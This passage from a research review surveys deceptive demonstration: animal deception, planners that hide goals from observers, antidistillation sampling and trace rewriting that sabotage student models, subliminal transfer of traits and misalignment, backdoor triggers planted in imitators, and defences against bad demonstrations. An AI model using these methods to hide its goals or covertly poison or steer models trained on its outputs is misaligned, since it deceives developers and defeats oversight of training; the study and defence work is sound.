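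The tendency to hide a preference is more widespread. *Casanovas are liars* (Bierbach, Makowicz and colleagues, 2013) compared ten related species and found that males' preferences weakened under observation in all but one. Males of the more sexually active species made misleading first advances more often. The study found no correlation between how aggressive a species was and how much its males' preferences weakened, which counts against the explanation that males spread their attention to avoid fighting over the female they both want. *Misleading mollies* reports that surface-dwelling males of the Atlantic molly mislead rivals but males from a cave population do not, although the cave fish can still see. The behaviour may disappear where it is usually too dark for rivals to watch.

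### Planning a path that misleads

Engineers have built agents that explicitly plan around what an observer believes, usually to keep a goal secret from an opponent. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) give the example of robbers heading for one of several banks while the police try to guess which. The robbers get a positive reward for reaching their bank if the police expect them elsewhere, and a negative one if the police have guessed correctly. Ornik and Topcu call this a belief-induced reward, because it depends on the observer's belief $B$ as well as the agent's state $s$ and action. Since each move can change both $s$ and $B$, the agent can use ordinary planning methods if it treats the pair $(s, B)$ as the state. Ideally, it knows what the police believe, how they revise that belief and how they will act on it, but the paper also discusses how to plan without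 some of this knowledge.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, model how an observer updates its belief. The observer knows the possible reward functions, but not which one the agent is pursuing. Let $Q_r(s,a)$ be the total reward under $r$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The observer adds up how far each action fell short of the best one for $r$:

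$$\Delta_r = \sum_{(s,a)} \Big(Q_r(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_r(s,a')\Big), \qquad P(r \mid \text{path}) \propto P(r)\,e^{\Delta_r}$$

If the path so far is optimal for $r$, then $\Delta_r = 0$. The more reward the path has lost, as measured by $r$, the less probable $r$ becomes.

In an invented example, an agent loses 1 unit for each step on a grid. It starts six steps below the midpoint between two goals, one three steps to the left of the midpoint and the other three steps to the right. The agent wants to reach the left goal, and the observer initially considers both goals equally likely. Each sideways step away from a goal adds two steps to the total route to that goal.

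| Route | Steps | Observer's belief in the left goal |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 9 | 88% after one step, 99.8% after three |
| Up, then left | 9 | 50% for six steps, then 88% |
| One step right, then up, then left | 11 | 12% for seven steps, then 50%, then 88% |

Going up first delays the inference without lengthening the path, because those steps are equally good for both goals. The detour to the right makes the wrong goal seem more probable for most of the walk but adds two steps. Neither trick works within three steps of the goal, because by then the agent has crossed the midline and the left goal is more probable. Masters and Sardina described this limit in general terms in 2017. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of that work, every path has a "last deceptive point", after which the true goal is the most probable. Within a certain radius of the goal, deception is no longer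 worthwhile and the agent should go straight there.

Liu and colleagues built two kinds of deceptive agent. The ambiguous agent considers only actions that bring it closer to its true goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It stops imitating a false goal once that goal becomes implausible. The irrational agent chooses its actions by a weighted mix of honest and deliberately irrational behaviour. The researchers tested both on a simple goal-recognition program and on 69 people who knew that the agent might be deceiving them. The participants identified the true goal less reliably than they did with an honest agent, although the goal became clearer as the agent moved. The irrational agent deceived observers more than the ambiguous one did, but earned less reward.

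### Hiding a reward across many runs

An observer with records of many runs is harder to deceive. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, consider forest rangers who want to patrol where the animals are without revealing those places to poachers. An earlier method makes the agent's choices as random as possible while keeping its expected reward above a chosen minimum. Chirra and colleagues prove that this reveals the reward to an observer who knows the resulting policy exactly and uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The reward the observer infers ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, for any minimum above what a completely random policy would earn.

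The method fails because it randomizes in proportion to reward, so better options remain more common. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between options worth 3, 2 and 1 units:

| Policy | Chooses 3 | Chooses 2 | Chooses 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly random | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2.58 |
| Strongly random | 37% | 33% | 30% | 2.07 |
| Misleading | 7% | 93% | 0% | 2.07 |

An observer needs about 50 records of the mildly random policy before the frequencies of neighbouring options differ by two standard errors, and about 2,500 records of the strongly random policy. But the agent gives up almost a third of its reward by using the strongly random policy, and the observer can still eventually learn the order of the options. For the same loss of reward, the misleading policy makes the second-best option look best, and more records make the observer more confident in that false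 conclusion.

Chirra and colleagues' own algorithm follows the misleading approach. It gives the agent an "anti-reward" for taking suboptimal trajectories, while guaranteeing a minimum true reward. In their experiments, it concealed the reward better than earlier methods. It also remained effective against two observers that allowed for deception.

An agent can also hide what it is able to do. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies a radar that chooses its signals within a limited budget. An adversary controls which signals are useful to the radar and tries to infer the budget from the radar's choices. If the radar passes over a signal that would have served it better, the adversary concludes that this signal exceeded the budget. Each such comparison gives an inequality, and the adversary is more confident in an estimate that satisfies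 all the inequalities by a wide margin.

The radar therefore chooses slightly worse signals so that its true budget satisfies the inequalities only narrowly. It picks a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, then changes its normal budget limits just enough to shrink the margin to at most $1-\eta$ times its original size. At $\eta = 0$, the radar behaves normally. As $\eta$ rises, it conceals more but departs further from its best behaviour. At $\eta = 1$, no margin remains.

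### From hiding a goal to installing a policy

Hiding a goal is often easier than installing a policy, because any false conclusion may be enough to hide a goal, while installing a policy requires the learner to reach one particular conclusion. Leading the learner there may require much worse behaviour from the demonstrator. Suppose the agent that chooses between 3, 2 and 1 units faces an observer that assumes the most frequent choice is the best. The agent can hide its favourite with the least loss of reward by taking option 2 in just over half of the rounds and option 3 in the rest, which lowers its average reward from 3 to about 2.5. If it wants the observer to adopt option 1, it has to take that option in just over half of the rounds, and its average falls to about 2.

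The police need to be wrong only until the robbers reach the bank, but a learner that trains on complete trajectories also sees where they end. On all three routes in the grid example, the observer is 99.8% certain of the true goal by the time the agent arrives. Delaying the observer's inference would therefore not lead such a learner to infer a false goal, though a behaviour cloner might copy the useless detour. Chirra and colleagues' approach is more relevant to steering because its effect persists when the observer sees many complete runs.

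Ornik and Topcu's planning method carries over most directly to a demonstrator, which can replace the observer's belief $B$ with the learner's current policy and plan how its own moves will change that policy. Brafman and Tennenholtz did much the same with a learner's two estimates, though their method would not work on a large neural network.

A path planner that takes a detour can recover the lost reward only during that run, while a demonstrator that installs a policy in a learner can recover its loss over many later rounds, as the scheming forager did.

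### When observers adapt

Deception can undermine itself if it becomes common. In the news report *Male fish deceive rivals about their top mate choice* (2008), Plath's team points out that copying cannot be evolutionarily stable if males can always deceive their rivals, because a male that ignored the deceptive display would have easy access to the better female.

The foraging example gives a rough idea of where this process might lead. Suppose that learners either copy a demonstrator's three trips or search for themselves, and then forage for ten more rounds. Copying an honest demonstrator saves a learner 3 units of searching, while copying a schemer loses it 10 units. If $b$ is the benefit of copying an honest demonstrator and $c$ the loss from copying a schemer, copying pays as long as the share of schemers is below

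$$m^* = \frac{b}{b+c} = \frac{3}{13} \approx 23\%.$$

A schemer loses $k = 21$ units on its staged trips and gains $g = 60$ if the learner copies them. Scheming therefore pays only if the share of learners that copy is above

$$q^* = \frac{k}{g} = \frac{21}{60} = 35\%.$$

When there are few schemers, more learners copy, so schemers gain more. As schemers become common, copying declines until scheming no longer brings a gain. Populations that adapt gradually may circle around these two values instead of settling on them. If schemers could mislead learners without any loss, for instance by showing old records, $q^*$ would be zero and copying would eventually disappear. If the learner foraged for only three more rounds, a schemer could not recover its loss, so nobody would stage the trips and learners could copy safely.

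Learners may tolerate frequent deception when ignoring a true signal is dangerous. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, notes that receivers normally evolve to ignore highly unreliable signals, but that frequent false signals can persist if responding to one does little harm. By the formula above, an animal that loses 1 unit by fleeing a false alarm and 100 by ignoring a real one should keep responding until about 99% of alarms are false. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* also finds that honest and deceptive signals can coexist, depending on how much punishment deceivers face.

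*The audience effect and the role of deception* (Castellano, Friard and Pilastro, 2016) describes a more detailed game for fish. One male chooses between a better and a worse female while a rival watches. He would spend a share $A$ of his time with the better female if he were alone, but he can display a weaker preference of $(1-K)A$, where $K$ is his degree of deception. The rival combines his own view of the females with what he learns from the display. He can also discount the display, or prefer the female that the first male seems to avoid.

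Deception works much better when the rival cannot judge the females well for himself. In one example with accurate judgement, the first male would spend 75% of his time with the better female but displays a preference of only 37.5%, which lowers a trusting rival's preference for her from 75% to 61%. In another example with poorer judgement, the first male prefers her 65% of the time and again displays half of that. The rival then prefers the worse female 71% of the time.

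But the rival does not always benefit from copying, because the female may refuse a second mate, or he may father only some of her young. If the better female has 15 eggs and the worse one 12, a rival who can tell them apart should copy only if he can expect to fertilize more than 80% of the better female's eggs. Otherwise he does better with the other female, and the first male has no reason to hide his preference. When both males judge the females poorly, this threshold falls to about 55%.

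Even when their interests conflicted, the average degree of deception in equilibrium stayed below 0.3, and the displayed preference still favoured the better female. Castellano and colleagues explain that deception is limited because the rival relies more on the display when the females are similar, which is also when being copied does less harm. When the females differ a lot, he can see the difference for himself. The model therefore accounts for watched males showing a weaker preference, but not for the reversal that Plath and colleagues observed. Castellano and colleagues suggest that males may really be changing their choice to avoid fights, but Bierbach and colleagues' comparison of species did not support this explanation.

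A display remains more trustworthy if faking it carries a penalty. In Castellano and colleagues' model, a male who hides his preference may lose his chance with the better female. The greater this loss, the more honest he is in equilibrium. If he loses nothing, his display carries no information. *Maynard Smith revisited* describes a more general version, Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that signals must put the sender at a disadvantage to be honest. It also cites an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when signalling carried a substantial disadvantage and disappeared when it carried little.

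Whether a learner should trust a demonstration it might copy depends on whether a deceiver loses more by giving it than an honest demonstrator does. A forager that believes patch A is richer gives up nothing, by its own estimate, when it eats there, while the schemer gives up 7 units on every trip. A learner that saw many such trips would have some reason to trust them, since a schemer's losses would grow with each one. It would not have this reason to trust a selection of old records, however many it saw.

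These forces protect learners only if the learners keep adapting, and even then the protection is delayed. In Mitri and colleagues' experiment, the blue light began to carry less information after generation 16, but the robots' attraction to it kept rising until generation 36. A learner whose policy is fixed after training cannot adapt, so a demonstrator can keep exploiting it for as long as it is in use.

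## Can a language model control what its imitators learn?

Many language models in use today are learners of this fixed kind. In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher) and then deploys the student. The student typically gets a question and the teacher's written reasoning, called a trace, and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. As Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, this is behaviour cloning. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action.

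Companies that sell access to a model want customers to read its traces but do not want rivals to train on them. Both groups receive the same text, so the traces must be useful to customers but poor training data for rivals. This is the demonstrator's problem again, where the utility $U$ is the student's failure and the cost $C$ is the loss of quality for customers.

### Favouring the words that harm a copier

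Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to produce such traces one token at a time. The company doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in student with parameters $\theta_P$. It also picks a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly the stand-in does at some task, such as how improbable it finds the correct solutions to a large set of maths problems. If the stand-in took one training step of size $\eta$ on a candidate token $x$, its loss would change by about

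$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(x \mid \text{text}; \theta_P) \big\rangle.$$

A positive value means cloning this token would make the stand-in worse. A LOLA agent similarly looks ahead through another agent's learning step.

Calculating this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a token. Savani and colleagues avoid this by reading the product the other way round. It is also the rate at which the token's log-probability rises when the stand-in's parameters move in the direction $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_P)$, which makes the stand-in worse. They therefore keep two copies of the stand-in, the original and one moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, and compare them:

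$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x \mid \text{text}; \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x \mid \text{text}; \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

The tokens that the damaged copy finds more likely than the original does are the ones that would damage a student. Running each copy once scores the whole vocabulary. The teacher, with parameters $\theta_T$, then samples its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(x \mid \text{text}; \theta_T) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\Big),$$

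where $\tau$ is the usual temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alteration.

In an invented example with $\tau = 1$, the teacher would normally choose one token 80% of the time and another 20%. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 1.4 higher for the second token, the odds change from 4:1 to roughly even, since $4e^{-1.4} \approx 1$. The same bonus would raise a one-in-a-million token to only about four in a million. Unless $\lambda$ is large, the method therefore mostly changes the choice between tokens that already have substantial probability under the teacher.

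Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the stand-in and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The student and the stand-in came from different model families, so the harm did not depend on guessing the copier's model correctly. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still get 70% right while its students ended up less accurate than they were before distillation. Raising the temperature instead had the same effect on students only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

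A teacher at 70% accuracy is still a worse product. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) put the trade-off at about a 40% drop in student accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The teacher's text can also become very strange. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, a teacher at about 70% accuracy starts its reasoning about a painter's sales with a string of unrelated words, several of them "fiber", before working out the right answer.

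### Making the damage harder to notice

A copier can throw away traces that look broken. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that about 59% of an average trace from antidistillation sampling had no meaningful content. Their own method deletes sentences from finished traces without changing how the teacher samples. It targets sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, which it finds by measuring how much the teacher attends to them many steps later. It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks, so the student sees the calculations but not the decisions behind them. It always keeps the problem statement and the final answer.

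The teacher wrote every remaining sentence, so this resembles selective display within a single trajectory. The teacher's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, stayed at 54.7% however many sentences Hartman and colleagues removed, because the teacher had already given its answer. Students did worse with more deletions, and a comparison with random deletions indicated that the choice of sentences mattered.

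Whether the damage is harder to notice depends on the measure. After up to five deletions, the traces stayed much closer to the originals in wording than those from the mildest setting of antidistillation sampling did. But they were also 24% more surprising to another language model, compared with 2% for that setting. A model that judged coherence, fluency and completeness gave the original traces 4.62, those with up to five deletions 4.34, and those with up to thirty 2.56. Customers who read a trace to check the answer can also no longer see where the teacher was uncertain, a loss that the accuracy figure does not measure.

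In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite each reasoning trace so that it still read well but made students trained on it less accurate. Another model repeatedly proposed instructions for the rewriter, and the researchers scored each one by training stand-in students on the rewritten traces and measuring how much accuracy they lost. The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. More capable students lost more, apparently because they learned the corrupted reasoning better. Paraphrasing the traces before training increased the harm.

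The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. But the rewriter was far larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher. A company protecting its best model would have no better model to do the rewriting, so it could not expect the same improvement.

### What further training repairs

These studies measured the students straight after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious copier would then train its model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. They tested antidistillation sampling under this assumption, with a 0.5-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a teacher three times as large. They used three strengths of alteration, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to normal. They repeated the two weaker settings with Llama-3.2-3B as the student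 and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives the students' average accuracy on three maths tests.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen, before reinforcement learning | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Clean | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Lightly altered (teacher loses 10%) | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mildly altered (teacher loses 30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
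| Heavily altered (teacher loses 86%) | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

Reinforcement learning closed the gap between Qwen students trained on clean traces and those trained on lightly or mildly altered ones. Heavy alteration did lasting harm, leaving the student 6 points below one that had never learned from the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to a very bad teacher.

The difference probably arises because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes gets right. With eight attempts at each problem, a student that has a 30% chance of success per attempt will have at least one correct attempt to learn from on 94% of problems, compared with only 8% for a student that has a 1% chance. Mildly altered traces can lower a student's success rate without eliminating its correct approaches, and the reward then favours those approaches over the bad habits.

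The Qwen result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the student without any distillation also reached 40.3%. Clean traces raised the final average score by only 0.3 points, so altering them could not remove much benefit. The best evidence comes from Minerva, one of the three tests, where clean traces raised the final score from 36.9% to 39.4%. Students trained on the lightly and mildly altered traces reached 39.3% and 39.2%, keeping nearly all of that gain.

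The Llama student did not recover, so the word "easily" in the paper's title fits only one of the two students. Its gap between clean and lightly altered traces grew from 1.4 points to 5.6, and both versions trained on altered traces finished below the student that had skipped distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may have had a worse teacher, and accept that antidistillation sampling can work in some cases. Which explanation is right would not matter to a company using the method, because its purpose is to make the teacher worse to learn from.

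Their stronger objection is practical. A company would probably not accept even a 10% loss of accuracy in its own product, and settings weak enough to avoid that loss left the Llama student about as accurate as clean traces did. Libon and colleagues add that a defence can be judged only against a specified copier with a specified number of queries and kind of access. Copiers that only cleaned up the traces before training recovered some of the lost accuracy. It is still unknown whether the harm from rewriting or deletion survives reinforcement learning, because Ma and colleagues trained their students mainly by imitation.

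### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from data unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. This is more surprising than a student becoming bad at maths after being trained on bad maths. *Nature* published the work in 2026, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated its main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

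Cloud and colleagues start with two copies of the same model. They give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation) telling it that it loves a certain animal. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. The other copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of these answers without seeing the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy does. They find similar effects when the teacher writes code or reasoning traces.

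Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect but found that it varied widely. When they used politicians instead of animals, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B and nearly absent in Ministral-8B. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but less strongly than numbers.

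Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about students that start from the same parameters as the teacher. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, summarise it as follows: a small enough imitation step, on any data at all, cannot move such a student away from the teacher as judged by the teacher's own loss. The reason is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the common starting point by a small change $\delta$. On a given input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how outputs respond to parameters. A student that reduces this difference takes the step $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, and

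$$\delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, even when the input is a list of numbers and the change was about owls. If the two models started from different parameters, their matrices would differ and the product could have either sign. The proof does not establish the size of the step, which may be far too small to affect behaviour.

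The teacher also needs far more data than a machine teacher does. Bharti and colleagues' linear cloner learned its whole policy from two well-chosen boards, but demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes. Nobody picks the number sequences for their effect on the student, and each carries only a weak signal of the preference.

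### Artefact or mechanism?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from one method of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's weight matrices and trains only a small addition to each one:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Developers use LoRA widely because it needs much less memory.

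Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning first strengthens and then weakens as the rank increases. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model under a prompt telling it that it was ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the same prompt, 13% with an empty prompt and 1% with Qwen's default prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on behaviour.

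In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, published in the same month, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training, but they interpreted it differently. Their explanation involves a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A system prompt about loving cats shifts these activations in a fairly constant direction. Researchers call such a direction a steering vector if adding it to the activations changes the model's behaviour. "Steering" in this sense is unrelated to choosing what a learner sees. Blank and colleagues found that training on the numbers the teacher wrote shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

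They tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference. When they reversed the shift in a trained student, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. The account also predicts which preferences will pass on. If adding an animal's direction to an untrained model did not make it favour that animal, as with raccoons and frogs, the student did not learn the preference either. Finally, the account explains why number sequences rarely carry a preference from one kind of model to another, since different models represent the same concept by different directions.

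Both groups agree that the effect occurs in some open models, depends on low-rank training (LoRA) in their experiments, and varies greatly with the trait and the model. It is most reliable between copies of the same model, although Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed between different kinds of model through ordinary language. The groups disagree about whether low-rank training creates the effect or makes a more general one visible. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights, students still learned the teacher's direction, but more weakly and less consistently, which favours the second explanation. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not disclosed, so outsiders cannot check whether those results depended on LoRA. The practical risk for anyone who trains with LoRA is the same under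 either explanation.

### Ten generations of owls

Language models increasingly train on text from models that were trained on other models' text. In September 2026, Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives such a chain. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. Each copy wrote number sequences, on which the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model. That copy wrote the numbers for the next, and so on for ten generations.

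The owl-loving teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Their immediate students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The first step removed almost half of the behaviour, and each later step removed about a tenth of what was left. Every generation trained only on its predecessor's numbers, so nothing competed with the trait, whereas a planted memory fades as other memories crowd it out.

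When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its activations were still shifted in the owl-lovers' direction on every test question. Adding this shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers under the same empty system prompt.

These chains were favourable cases, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for the unusually large share of their answers that passed the filter. Eight teachers made with the same recipe all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some kept writing words instead of numbers. A teacher with few passing answers leaves its student little to train on. In a separate chain that began with one of these teachers, the trait died out.

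### Hitting a neighbouring target

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, asked in October 2026 what else a student picks up. For a teacher with trait $z$, they measured how much training on its outputs raised the log-probability of every possible answer $z'$, averaged over ten questions $q$:

$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}$$

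They did this for sets of 30 colours, 30 cities and 30 animals, across five open models and several kinds of data. The gains spread to related traits. For example, numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald".

The teacher's own trait gained the most in about 25% of 900 cases, compared with the 3.3% expected if all 30 traits were equally likely to do so. In the other 75.3%, another trait gained more. A demonstrator could therefore expect to move a student towards preferences similar to the intended one, but not to control exactly which preference it ends up with. The targeting became somewhat more precise as training went on, because an early shift shared by similar traits gave way to more specific shifts.

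### A worse copier and a chosen goal

Spoiling a student model's maths is easier than making it behave in one particular way, much as hiding a goal is easier than installing a policy. To produce a specific behaviour, the teacher's influence must add up in the same direction over thousands of training steps, in a student whose details the teacher's owner may not know. The owner can make students worse, at least until they train further, but the evidence that the owner can instil a chosen behaviour is weaker for broader behaviours.

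A model's owner can train a single triggered response into its imitators. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues had the rewriter edit 10% of the traces to include a statement linking a secret trigger to a chosen response, so that the owner could later prove that somebody had copied the model. With five test questions, they detected the response in all trials of a student based on Llama-3.1-8B and in 98% of trials of one based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Llama-3.2-3B, they needed 20 questions to reach 99%. The test almost never flagged models that had not trained on the traces. The planted response is a backdoor, like the one in Kalra and colleagues' racing policy.

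A preference is broader, since it affects answers to many differently worded questions. Subliminal learning can instill a preference, but mainly when the student is a copy of the teacher's base model. The preference often appears only under the prompt used in training, and the method gives imprecise control over which preference the student learns.

A goal would have to guide the student's choices in situations the teacher's outputs never covered. The nearest result comes from Cloud and colleagues, who also passed on a general tendency towards misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what developers intend. The 2026 studies of reproduction, repetition and cross-trait transfer tested only preferences. Savani and colleagues tested their formula only for doing harm, but it could in principle be used to pursue a chosen target, because the loss $\ell$ can measure any behaviour and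 the teacher can favour tokens that lower it instead of raising it.

In all these experiments, people also chose the target and either altered the teacher's sampling, edited its traces or wrote its system prompt. The experiments do not show a model working out by itself which outputs would change its imitators. To use Savani and colleagues' method unaided, a model would need a stand-in for the copier and a way to calculate the copier's learning step while writing.

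If somebody did install a preference, the training that repaired the Qwen student's maths might not remove it. A preference for owls does not affect whether a maths answer is right, so rewarding correct answers would not directly train it away. Neither Vo and colleagues nor Zhao and Zhong trained their students on a reward, so nobody has yet measured how long such a preference would last.

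## Can a learner tell that it is being steered?

The owl-lovers' number sequences still transmitted the preference for owls after passing a filter that discarded everything except numbers. A learner often can't detect steering by reading one record at a time, because a steering demonstrator can use records that are true, or false ones that look ordinary. The learner has to compare the records with one another or with what happens when it acts on them.

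### Comparing demonstrations with one another

If most demonstrations are good, the bad ones should disagree with them. Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, built a cloner on this assumption. It gives each demonstration $d$ a weight $w_d$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{w}\,\max_{\pi}\; -\sum_{d} w_d \sum_{s,a} \tilde p(s,d)\,\pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad \sum_d w_d = M,$$

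where $\tilde p(s,d)$ is how often demonstration $d$ visits state $s$. The inner step finds the most random policy that still matches the average features of the weighted demonstrations. The outer step then moves weight to the demonstrations that leave this policy least random, which are the ones that agree. $M$ is the number of demonstrations that the learner expects to be trustworthy.

Suppose six demonstrations pass the same junction, four turning left and two turning right, and $M$ is 4. If the learner keeps the four that turned left, its policy there is deterministic, while any other choice would mix the two directions. It would keep those four even if they were bad and the other two were good. Demonstrations that turn at random are easier to remove, because they also disagree with each other.

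On a 5-by-5 grid, the method gave zero weight to bad demonstrations, but the policy's accuracy still fell from 100% to 83% with an adversarial demonstration and to 92% with a random one. On two standard control problems, the method kept its performance as long as bad demonstrations were a minority, while the rival methods lost theirs. Once bad demonstrations outnumbered good ones, every method ended up close to random behaviour, and only random demonstrations could still be detected.

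The demonstrators here are "adversarial" only in a weak sense. In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, a fuller version of the work, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues produced the bad demonstrations by replacing each correct action with its opposite. They had tired or ignorant teachers in mind. Like the anti-expert, such a demonstrator has no aim of its own and hides nothing. The method also assumes that the learner knows $M$.

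A schemer can avoid this filter by not disagreeing with anyone. The scheming forager staged its three trips in fog, while the 297 genuine trips took place in clear weather. A cloner that can see fog will find the two sets perfectly consistent, so it has no reason to lower any weight.

*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) tested deliberate tampering. The learner starts with a set of trajectories guaranteed to be clean. It cuts each new trajectory into two or three parts and compares each part with the corresponding parts of the clean trajectories. One measure is how much their states and actions overlap, and another is the distance between their paths. A classifier uses both to accept or reject the part. The learner then clones a separate policy for each stage of the task from the clean and accepted parts, and switches policies as it moves from one stage to the next.

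Dasgupta tried this on LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The attacker altered 30%, 60% or 90% of the trajectories, either by changing a run of consecutive actions or by using knowledge of the rewards to choose the most important steps. In one test, it changed 60% of the actions in 60% of the trajectories, in the later part of each. An ordinary cloner's median reward was −17. Dasgupta's learner discarded the second half of each trajectory and reached 270, about the normal score.

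The guaranteed clean trajectories contributed more to the learner's recovery than the repair did. Whenever the learner rejected both halves, its reward was exactly 268.76, presumably because it then had only the clean set to train on. When it kept one half, its reward was between 261 and 277. It evidently already had enough clean data to do the task, and the filter helped mainly by keeping bad data out. The classifier labeled 75% of whole trajectories and 69% of halves correctly, though it accepted fewer than 10% of the bad ones.

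Dasgupta added an exception to the filter for unusual parts that earn nearly as much reward as clean ones, because the filter would otherwise throw away new and better ways of doing the task. A demonstrator with its own interests could use this exception by showing runs that benefit it and only slightly reduce the learner's reward. Dasgupta's attacker did not know about the filter, and he expects a smart attacker to change its trajectories to get past it.

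### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

A learner that knows who supplied each record can judge demonstrators instead of single demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that all demonstrators pursue roughly the same reward, with weights $\theta$, but that each has a bias $\epsilon_i$ and a precision $\beta_i$. Demonstrator $i$ then behaves as

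$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}$ is the value of an action under the reward as that demonstrator sees it. A low $\beta_i$ means that the demonstrator often picks inferior actions by accident. The learner estimates all these quantities together and then acts on $\theta$ alone.

This worked well with poor demonstrators. In a grid world, it improved on ordinary maximum entropy learning by 30% on average. In LunarLander, with three imprecise and biased demonstrators, the learner earned 1.28 times the reward of the best one, compared with 0.68 times for the same method without the skill estimates. Beliaev and Pedarsani generated the biases at random or used partly trained agents and human players, and none of these demonstrators was trying to mislead the learner.

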